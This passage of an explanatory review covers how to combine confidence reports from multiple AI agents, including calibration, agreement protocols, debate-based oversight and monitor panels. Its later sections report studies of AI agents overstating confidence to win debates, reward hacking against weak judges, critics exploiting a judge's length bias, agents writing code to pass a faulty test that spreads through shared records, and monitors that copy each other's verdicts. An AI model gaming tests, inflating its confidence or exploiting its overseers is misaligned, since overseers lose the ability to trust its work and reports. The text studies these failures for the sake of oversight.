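| First observer's confidence after seeing x = 1 | 76% | 84% |
| Second observer's confidence after seeing x = 3 | 62% | 83% |
| Weight of the second observation relative to the first (a₂/a₁) | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Sensitivity of the pair | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The ideal weight for each observation is 1/σ², so the second should count one ninth (0.11) as much as the first. When τ is 1, the second observer knows that most of what it sees is noise, so it stays unsure and the pair comes close to the ideal. When τ is 10, the second observer is often sure, and the pair follows it too often. The second observer has a third of the first one's sensitivity, which is below the 41% limit for pairs who share uncalibrated confidence. Calibrated reports make up for this difference in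 sensitivity when τ is 1, but not when τ is 10.

The loss is small here. With τ at 10, the better observer is right 96.8% of the time and the pair 96.7%. But the log-odds rule, which for two members means following the surer one, should never do worse than the best member if its premises hold. Its independence premise fails because questions are hard for both observers when d is close to 0 and easy for both when d is far from 0. Both are wrong on 1.3% of questions, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent.

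An example shows how this misleads the pair. Suppose τ is 10, the first observer sees 1 and is 84% sure that d is positive, and the second sees −3.5 and is 87% sure that d is negative. The pair answers negative, but someone who knew both observations would put the chance that d is positive at 72%. The disagreement is evidence that d is close to 0, where the second observer's noise easily produces the wrong sign. Neither observer could allow for that when it reported.

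### Worse than either member

The damage can be much larger. Here are two hypothetical agents that answer 100 two-option questions and state either 80% or 60% confidence.

| Agent A states | Agent B states | Questions | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 60% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60% | 80% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the agents always give the same answer. Each agent is right on 40 of the 50 questions where it states 80% confidence and on 30 of the 50 where it states 60%, so both are perfectly calibrated and score 70%. The highest-confidence rule scores 60% because whenever the agents disagree, the more confident one is wrong.

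Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that if we know only that each agent is calibrated, any rule guaranteed to do no worse than the least accurate agent must essentially always follow the same agent. The rule may switch only when another agent is completely certain. If accuracy is measured by squared error instead of the number of right answers, averaging the agents' probabilities provides the guarantee.

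A group that wants more than this needs to know how the agents' reports relate to each other. In the example, a record of past disagreements would show that it is better to follow the less confident agent, and the pair would then score 80%.

### Calibration within groups of cases

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, strengthens calibration by requiring it for particular kinds of question. An agent is multicalibrated over a collection of groups of cases if it is calibrated within every group. The groups can overlap, so the same question may belong to the medical, Tamil and arithmetic groups at once.

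Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure the error within a group as

Σ (share of the group's answers with confidence v) × (v − share of those answers that are correct)²

where the sum runs over all confidence levels v. The definition tolerates larger errors in smaller groups.

A simple procedure can correct an agent's confidence scores after the fact. It finds the group and confidence level where the squared gap, multiplied by the share of all cases affected, is largest. It replaces the confidence there with the actual share of correct answers, then repeats. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the product it removes, so the procedure must end.

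Fedorova and colleagues show that even within one subject, confidence can match accuracy on average but be wrong for particular groups of answers. They used a program to estimate how likely a small model's answers were to be right, then corrected the estimates by topic. Among computer security answers with estimates of 70% to 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. A log-odds vote would give all these answers a weight of about 1.16, when the first group should get 0 and the second 2.27.

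The researchers therefore added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim. On four sets of questions, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting by topic alone. Extra groups help only if they reveal errors that the existing groups don't.

Language is another grouping that matters in practice. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models. In English, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. In other languages, their accuracy fell by 3.5 points but their confidence by only 1.8. Confidence fell too little in 301 of the 325 model-language pairs. Fitting a separate correction for each language, using 500 labelled questions per language, reduced the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English correction left the models underconfident.

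Multicalibration can't remove the problem of consensually wrong questions, because nobody can pick them out without an answer key. It helps if these questions are concentrated in a group that someone can recognise. If most of an agent's confident errors are about capital cities, a correction for geography questions will lower its confidence in those answers, but also in its answers about the capitals it knows.

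### Calibration given the partner's last report

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) groups cases by what the other agent has just said. In its example, a medical model and a doctor take turns stating the probability of an outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. Neither sees all of the other's evidence. They stop when their probabilities are close enough, and later they learn the actual outcome.

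An agent is conversation-calibrated if its reports stay calibrated given its partner's latest report. For example, if the doctor is conversation-calibrated, then among all patients for whom the model reports 50% and the doctor then reports 70%, 70% have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of reports and in every round.

The two observers in the earlier example do not meet this condition if they just repeat their private reports. When one says 84% positive and the other says 87% negative, the second observer's answer is right only 28% of the time. An ideal second observer that heard the 84% first could use all the evidence in one reply. It would work out what its partner had seen, combine that with its own observation, and report a 72% chance that d is positive.

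Conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than ideal reasoning. An ideal Bayesian, who updates correctly on everything it has seen and heard, would be calibrated given the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues require calibration only given the latest report, and an algorithm can learn to meet this requirement from past cases. Their work builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two Bayesians with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event, even if their evidence differs.

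### Why disagreement has to shrink

Collina and colleagues prove that two conversation-calibrated agents will usually come to agree. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of disease, the doctor replies with 70%, and 70% of such patients do have the disease. On these patients, the average squared error is 0.25 for the model's predictions and 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for the doctor's. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point disagreement.

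For any two numbers v′ and v, take the cases where the partner says v′ and the agent replies v. If the event happens in a share v of them, the reply lowers the average squared error in those cases by (v − v′)². So if the agents' reports still differ by at least ε in more than a share δ of all cases, the next report lowers the average squared error over all cases by at least ε²δ. Squared error can't go below zero, so the agents can disagree this much only a limited number of times.

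With enough past cases to learn from, the agents agree to within ε in all but a share δ of cases after at most

2 / (ε²δ)

rounds, where a round is one report by one agent. If they want to be within 10 percentage points on 90% of cases, the limit is 2/(0.01 × 0.1) = 2,000 rounds. With perfect conversation calibration it would be 1,000. Even that is too cautious, since the average squared error of calibrated reports is at most 0.25, which leaves room for only about 250 reductions of 0.001. The theorem sets an upper limit, and real conversations may end much sooner.

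The amount of data is a greater obstacle. Collina and colleagues' method for making an ordinary model conversation-calibrated needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which is a billion at the same tolerances. That figure allows for cases chosen to be as difficult as possible, so a stable task might need far fewer. The agents must also receive the right answer after each case.

Unlike most of the rules for combining votes, the theorem also limits error. Apart from a term that shrinks with more data, the average squared error of the final reports is no higher than that of the model's or the doctor's first reports. But the doctor makes that first report after hearing the model's, so the guarantee doesn't cover how well the doctor would have done alone. A doctor who ignored the patient and repeated a well-calibrated model's number would satisfy conversation calibration, agree at once, and perhaps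 do worse than the same doctor working alone.

### More than two agents

In a larger group, calibration given everyone's latest report quickly becomes impractical. If five agents each use ten levels of confidence, there are 100,000 combinations to learn. Collina and colleagues avoid this by making one agent central. Its reports must be calibrated given the latest report of every other agent, taken one at a time. The others need only be calibrated given the central agent's latest report. Once everyone is within ε/2 of the central agent, any two agents are within ε of each other.

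The paper's introduction puts the limit for n agents at 2n/(ε²δ) rounds, or 10,000 for five agents at the tolerances used above. The proof in its appendix supports a weaker limit. It halves the tolerance to ε/2, which cuts each improvement to a quarter. The key step also appears to establish only one improvement per full cycle of speakers, whereas the theorem counts one per turn. The agents still have to agree eventually, but by that reasoning the limit for five agents would be about 100,000 turns.

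### Agreement on less than the group knows

Agents can agree without having used all of their evidence. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two coin flips. Alice sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and both must predict whether the coins differ. Seeing only one coin doesn't help with this, so both report 50% and agree immediately. Their reports are perfectly calibrated, even given what the other has said. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer.

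Agreement also doesn't mean that the answer is right in a particular case. Conversation calibration averages over all cases that produce the same pair of reports, so it doesn't distinguish the misleading questions among them from the ordinary ones.

The 2025 paper works out when a conversation can do as well as someone who sees everyone's information. It compares the final reports with those of the best predictor of a certain type, such as a weighted sum of all the evidence with limits on the weights. This requires two further conditions:

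- **Using one's own evidence.** Among cases with the same latest report from the partner and the same reply, no predictor of the chosen type that sees only the agent's own evidence could have done better than the reply. This prevents the doctor from simply repeating the model.
- **A place to start.** Whenever a predictor that sees all the evidence can beat a constant guess, a predictor that sees only one agent's evidence must also be able to beat it, if only slightly.

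The coins fail the second condition because neither is useful alone, but weighted sums satisfy it. Suppose Bob measures a signal plus background noise, and Alice measures only the background. If the background's standard deviation is three times the signal's, Bob's measurement alone explains 10% of the variance in the signal and Alice's explains none. Together they can recover the signal exactly by subtracting Alice's measurement from Bob's.

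No formula that combines their separate first predictions can achieve this, because Alice's best first prediction is the same number whatever she measures, so it reveals nothing about her measurement. Conversation can overcome this limit. Once Bob has shared his prediction, Alice can use her measurement to work out how much of it came from the background and correct it.

The guarantee takes effect slowly. For Bayesian agents and weighted sums, the upper bound on the remaining shortfall shrinks as the inverse sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. The proofs also assume honest reports, so they don't cover agents that misreport on purpose.

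### Testing the idea on language models

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested whether AI agents do better when they exchange calibrated probabilities instead of answers. They first use a simple model to show that an answer alone can leave out information another agent needs. Suppose Alice's first piece of evidence makes yes 70% likely. Bob's evidence either raises this to 85% or lowers it to 55%. Alice also has a second piece of evidence, but whether it favours yes or no depends on Bob's evidence.

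If Bob reports 55%, Alice can interpret her remaining evidence, which may bring the probability down to 45% and change the answer to no. If Bob reports only his answer, he says yes whichever evidence he has, so Alice can't tell which it is and repeats her own yes. The pair agrees immediately, but in a quarter of all cases its answer is not the one the full evidence supports.

This only works if the probabilities are reliable. Shi and colleagues considered an agent that overstates its confidence and also leans towards what its partner just said. Suppose an agent adds half of the partner's distance from 50% to its own estimate. If it reports 65%, its own estimate is 55% when the partner has said 70%, but 65% when the partner has said 50%. Distinguishing these cases requires the partner's last number as well as the agent's, so the researchers trained a small network on past conversations to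 correct the agent's number using both.

They then gave pairs of agents small mazes to solve. Each agent saw half of the squares, and the pair had to choose every move correctly. With small networks trained on mazes, exchanging probabilities worked better than exchanging moves, and success rose over four rounds. When they distorted the probabilities with overconfidence and leaning, success collapsed. Correcting for the partner's last report restored nearly all of it.

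Results were more mixed for four OpenAI language models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini. Exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves for three of them, and only a little better for GPT-4.1-mini. The correction at least doubled every model's average success after four rounds compared with uncorrected probabilities.

Some of this gain had little to do with uncertainty. The mazes ran from top left to bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5. All four models still solved far fewer mazes than the small networks trained on the task.

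A corrected number helped GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano more than their partner's full response did. When they received the full response, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the whole map.

### How sure the group should be

A group that has settled on an answer may also have to say how likely that answer is to be right. Suppose two agents agree and each is 90% sure. If their evidence is independent, their odds multiply to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If they are repeating the same evidence, the second report adds nothing and the group should stay at 90%. Both agents can be perfectly calibrated in either case, so their individual records don't show whether the group should report 90% or 98.8%.

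*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* handles this with a discount, w, that scales down the combined evidence. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log odds of the two agents' confidence, the group's log odds are

w(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) when the agents agree, and w|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| when they disagree.

In a disagreement, the group takes the surer agent's answer. The table shows the result for three values of w.

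| | w = 1 | w = 0.65 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents are 90% sure of the same answer | 98.8% | 94.6% | 90.0% |
| One is 90% sure, and the other is 70% sure of the opposite | 79.4% | 70.6% | 66.3% |

The researchers tested 30 pairs of open models on five tasks, including science questions and hate speech detection. Each agent answered, read the other's reasoning and answered again. The program first corrected each agent's confidence scores against known answers. It then kept an agent's second answer only if the agent's confidence had risen by more than a set amount, and combined the two agents' confidence.

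They fitted w to separate data for every pair, for two versions of the method and for two sources of confidence. The best value was below 1 in 118 of the 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, so the agents' combined evidence was usually worth about two thirds of what independence would imply. With confidence from token probabilities, the average results over the five tasks were as follows.

| Source of the final confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
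|---|---|---|
| The better agent alone, after discussion | 0.029 | 0.221 |
| Both agents, combined as if independent | 0.100 | 0.215 |
| Both agents, combined with the discount | 0.055 | 0.206 |

The discount almost halved the calibration error of the combined reports, from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. The single agent was even better calibrated, but its Brier score was the worst of the three. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, and discussion had made its answers less accurate on four of the five tasks.

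The agents' interaction can explain only part of the overlap in evidence that *Confidence Composition* attributes to it, because language models share many errors before any discussion. The discussion may also have contributed little to the method's performance, although the paper describes it as essential. In the paper's own comparison table, combining the agents' first answers without any discussion ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as the full method. The median difference was 0.08 points with token probabilities and 0.45 with stated confidence.

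A single discount is easy to fit, but like any factor shared by all members, it can't change the group's answer, and sometimes the answer should change. On the question about Philadelphia, for example, the right correction was to subtract the starting odds that the vote had counted repeatedly.

The discount would also have to fall as the group grows. The researchers tested only two agents. If ten agents agree and each is 90% sure, a discount of 0.65 still gives a probability above 99.9999%. Yet the panel of 32 language models that judged inferences between sentences was worth only about two independent votes. If all 32 agreed and each was 90% sure, a discount of about 0.06 would give 98.8%, the same probability as two independent agents who are each 90% sure.

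## When agents gain by sounding sure: debate and oversight

A discount for shared evidence, or a correction for a partner's last report, works only if agents report their true confidence. An agent that is rewarded when others accept its answer has a reason to overstate its confidence. Its stated confidence then depends on its reward as well as its evidence.

### What pays for honesty and what pays for certainty

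Suppose an agent believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right. Under a proper scoring rule, which some developers use in training, the agent gets its highest expected score by stating 60% confidence. One such rule gives a score of 1 − (outcome − p)², where p is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a debate, the agent instead earns 1 point if a judge picks its answer and nothing otherwise. Suppose the judge can't tell which answer is right and picks the agent's answer with a probability of 20% plus half of its stated confidence.

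| Stated confidence | Average pay under the scoring rule | Average pay in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The agent's best report is 60% under the scoring rule and 99% in the debate. The debate column would be the same even if the agent believed its answer had only a 10% chance of being right, so it will report 99% every time. Relabelling that 99% as the agent's average accuracy would restore calibration, but the reports still wouldn't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

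An overseer could pay for both. If the agent earns its debate point plus k times its score, its best report is

belief + 0.25/k

up to a maximum of 100%. With k at 1, an agent that believes 60% reports 85%. With k at 10, it reports 62.5%. Some exaggeration always remains. A judge who knew the formula could subtract the excess, but not at the top of the scale: with k at 1, every belief from 75% upwards turns into a report of 100%. And if the overseer learns the right answer in only one case out of ten, the score has to count ten times as much to have the same effect.

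Ordinary training may already encourage language models to sound sure. Developers often train them with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that when researchers attached different confidence scores to two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

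### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured how models' confidence changes as they argue. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, met in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. These bets measure confidence in winning, not in being right, and policy motions have no correct answer to check against. But exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated bets would average 50%.

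The researchers also ran debates between two copies of the same model, in three versions.

| Debaters | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates that ended with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, each able to see the other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

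The models grew more confident as they heard the arguments against them. A debater who is winning should become more confident, but their opponent should then lose confidence by as much.

Bluffing doesn't seem to explain the high bets. In the first three versions the opponent never saw the bets, and making them visible hardly changed them. Prasad and Nguyen suspect some strategy because a model's bet differed from the estimate in its written reasoning in 20.4% of cases when bets were public, compared with 17.6% when they were private. But the share of bets above the estimate rose only from 14.8% to 15.7%. The models seem to be overconfident rather than bluffing, as one might expect if training had rewarded a confident manner.

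Either way, a judge would learn little from bets like these about who has the better case, because they barely differ from one debater to the next. The models' opening bets had a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 35 for human college debaters in an earlier study that the paper cites. On average, those humans put their chance of winning at 65%, similar to the models. It is unclear whether the surer model won more often, because the AI judges disagreed with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about who had won.

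Telling models to also consider why their opponent might win helped. Their bets rose by only 3.1 points over the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

### How far confident wording sways a judge

An agent gains by sounding sure only if the judge favors confident answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every AI judge tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, whether or not they were correct.

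The effect varies widely between judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a model rewrite the worse answer to sound certain and the better one to sound less certain. Of the verdicts that were right before the rewriting, 5.9% became wrong with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, 35.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 68.4% with Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. These figures include verdicts that would have changed after any rewriting, so the effect of the wording itself is probably somewhat smaller.

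Tone has little effect on stronger judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used questions about common misconceptions and made the wrong answers assertive and the right answers hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, and two open models did so 92.4% and 92.8% of the time. Invented academic citations reduced accuracy far more. When the wrong answer included them, Opus was right 78.8% of the time and the weakest judge, Gemma 4 26B, only 51.0%. A warning in the prompt about this kind of bias raised those figures to 90.6% and 74.8%.

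The results for tone may overstate how well judges resist a speaker who sounds sure. Strong models probably know most of these misconceptions already, and a judge that knows the answer doesn't need to rely on how the speaker sounds. Oversight is hardest when the judge doesn't know the answer. But the citations misled the same judges on the same kind of question, so an agent that wants to win has more to gain from offering something that resembles evidence than from stating higher confidence.

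The judging procedure also affects how much assertive phrasing sways a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compared three procedures and found that more assertive phrasing moved verdicts towards the assertive answer by at most 2 percentage points under the most robust procedure and by 8 to 14 points under the least robust one.

A judge that sides with a wrong answer does more harm if it is also sure of its verdict. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, therefore proposed a "confidence-weighted persuasion override rate":

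(sum of the judge's confidence in its wrong verdicts) ÷ (sum of its confidence in all verdicts)

Suppose a judge gets three verdicts out of ten wrong. If it is 90% confident in the wrong verdicts and 60% confident in the right ones, its confidence-weighted error rate, the share of its total confidence placed on wrong verdicts, is 2.7 ÷ 6.9, or 39%. If it is 50% confident in the wrong verdicts and 90% confident in the right ones, the rate is 1.5 ÷ 7.8, or 19%. A rate above the plain error rate of 30% means that the judge is more confident, on average, when it is wrong. Halving every confidence would leave the rate unchanged, so the rate reflects accuracy and discrimination but does not measure calibration.

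In the experiments, one copy of a small open model explained the correct answer neutrally, a second argued forcefully for a false one, and a third judged. Most of the five models tested were least prone to confident errors when each side wrote about 90 to 120 words. One of them, Phi-4, stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong. In every debate, only the false side was told to be emotional and admit no doubt, so the study can't separate the effect of confidence from that of emotion or of trying harder to persuade.

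A debater's style can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about who had committed a crime in a detective puzzle. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study included only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such styles is probably smaller.

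A confident tone wasn't one of the four styles, but AI often takes one with people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than language models did.

### Why debate might favour the truth anyway

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI through adversarial debate. The debate is a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, and a human judges it. The debates are needed only for training. Afterwards, an agent can give the answer it would have defended.

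The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one agent presents a long calculation with a mistake in it. The judge could never check the whole calculation, but the other agent can point to the line with the mistake, and the judge can check that line without relying on how confident either agent sounds.

A debater's incentive to be honest depends on how often the opponent can show the flaw in a false answer. For example, an appealing false answer might win 70% of the debates in which nobody exposes its flaw and lose all of those in which somebody does. If opponents expose the flaw in a share e of debates, the false answer wins 0.7 × (1 − e) of all debates. Once e is above about 29%, it wins less than half the time, and a debater does better to defend the true answer. If the judge can't follow the refutation, e is effectively zero and the false answer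 still wins 70% of debates.

Theorists have tried to make refutation easier. The original debate scheme assumed that the honest side could do an impractically large amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. Obfuscated arguments remain a concern because they contain an error but are so complicated that the opponent can't show the judge where it is.

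Early experiments mostly used reading comprehension, with a judge who couldn't see the text. Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports more success when debaters could quote the hidden text and the judge could ask questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Persuasion and truth probably went together here because a debater's most persuasive move was to quote the passage that settled the question.

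Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate no longer consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. Elasky and colleagues point out that some of the earlier gains may have come from showing the judge hidden evidence, rather than from better checking of the evidence it already had.

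### When judges have gained accuracy

In more recent experiments, debate has helped human judges more than "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar contrast for judgments about obscure scientific and technical developments. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to a still low 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

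However, the judges' own confidence was informative. Their verdicts after reading a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. The judges gave these ratings before talking to one another, so overstating their confidence would not have helped them win an argument.

Debate helps AI judges less consistently. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, and debate helped in three. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, and the judge rejected right answers about equally often under both.

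In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge treated the critic's disagreement as testimony, mostly summarised it, and did much less checking once the critic had spoken. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique was enough. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and because the two conditions always occurred together, their separate effects are unknown.

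Some judges may also struggle with an adversarial format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models tried to settle their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. For one pair of models, with the weakest judge, this method did 6.3% better than debate, but it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger judges.

These studies show how well a judge copes with existing debaters, but a debater in training will also learn whatever wins debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. When the judge saw only the model's solution, its approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning to win approval. In the debate version, a copy of the model criticised each solution and was rewarded with the share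 of the judge's votes that the solution did not win. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, and debate kept accuracy up through much more training. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

But the critic could also exploit the judge. In trial runs without a length limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured lengthy text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real flaw. They expect debate training to teach models to exploit the judge unless someone constrains the debaters.

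### Calibrated on average, wrong where it matters

Requiring calibration may not let an overseer avoid these problems, because calibration doesn't constrain which cases an agent gets wrong. If an agent states 95% confidence on each of 1,000 cases and is right on 950, it is perfectly calibrated whichever 50 it gets wrong.

Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 cases are critical, and that an error on a critical case does 100 units of harm, while any other error does one. If the agent's errors fall at random, an average of 2.5 will be critical, and the total harm will be about 300 units. If the errors are exactly the 50 critical cases, the total is 5,000. The two versions have the same expected calibration error (zero), Brier score (0.0475) and AUROC (0.5), because none of these measures accounts for how much harm an error does.

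An honest agent can have such a record through bad luck, or because the critical cases are also misleading ones. An agent that gains from particular errors can produce the same record on purpose, and a calibration requirement won't penalize it. A scoring rule will, if the overseer eventually learns the right answers. Under the rule at the start of this section, a wrong answer at 95% earns 0.9 points less than a right one. That difference deters an agent that would gain half a point from the error, but not one that would gain five. The rule protects critical cases only if their scores count for more, in line with the stakes.

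*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, shows why this matters for debate.

The 2025 sketch considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It describes how debate training could make the agent mostly honest. One of its four key claims is that the agent's work can tolerate some errors. Fifty errors in 1,000 cases may be tolerable if they are scattered, but not if they are concentrated on the critical cases.

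One remedy is for the overseer to test the agent on critical cases. A random sample of 100 cases will contain about five errors in either version of the example, so it won't show whether the errors are concentrated in critical cases. A sample of 20 critical cases will contain about one error if the agent's errors are random, and 20 if they are concentrated there. This amounts to multicalibration with critical cases as one of the groups.

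The overseer then needs to know which cases are critical and the right answers to some of them. The results carry over to unscored cases only if the agent treats them like scored ones. The problem can also recur on a smaller scale, because an agent calibrated across all critical cases may still fail on the two or three most important ones.

### Separate verdicts and evidence that others can check

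An overseer can also rely less on confidence and more on evidence. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had groups of agents discuss logic puzzles about truth-tellers, liars and spies. Letting the agents see each other's confidence helped little. The best predictor of improvement was whether agents changed their answers in response to valid reasoning.

Evidence helps only if the judge acts on it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge could inspect a database to check whether another agent had moved the data correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it still failed the work when it had seen a false verdict from an earlier "expert" check. Without that verdict, it passed the same work.

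In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges voted independently after reading a debate, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5%. In groups where judges discussed the debate afterwards, the discussion did not improve accuracy. These results are a reason to collect each judge's verdict before that judge sees anyone else's.

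Discussion that had to end in consensus lowered the accuracy of panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy was low to begin with because the researchers had given some of the judges false background beliefs. When consensus wasn't required, judges who alone held the right answer were slightly more confident than judges who alone held a wrong one (81.5 compared with 78.7 out of 100). They still gave in more often (29.3% of cases compared with 21.1%), although that difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for confidence. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five different models from 58.3% to 64.3%.

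A panel of monitors can miss much more bad work when its members share verdicts. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad work, and the panel lets bad work through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens in 0.1% of cases. But suppose the second and third monitors see the first one's verdict and each copy it half of the time. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 3.0%, of bad work, which is about 30 times as much. Each monitor still misses 10%, so checking its individual record, including its calibration, would not detect the change.

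*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strongly agents can influence one another. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated this way. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

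Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Some might have cheated without an example, since in another experiment 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading only that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. But a rejected cheat stays in the record, where it still shows other agents how to pass the test.

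The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid studied agents that do the work, not agents that monitor it, and found that a way of behaving spread among them rather than a mistaken belief. Monitors might resist better. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to assume that monitors stay independent once they can read each other's verdicts or the records of the agents they supervise. An overseer can test for this by giving monitors questions with known answers, first separately and then together, and counting how often they miss the same questions.

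Keeping monitors apart permanently would also prevent honest agents from influencing the others. When one agent in a team cheated, 61 of 80 others followed. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat made no difference. Despite a warning, 82% of agents cheated once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Monitors could therefore give their first verdicts separately, then share specific, checkable warnings before anyone records the work as accepted.
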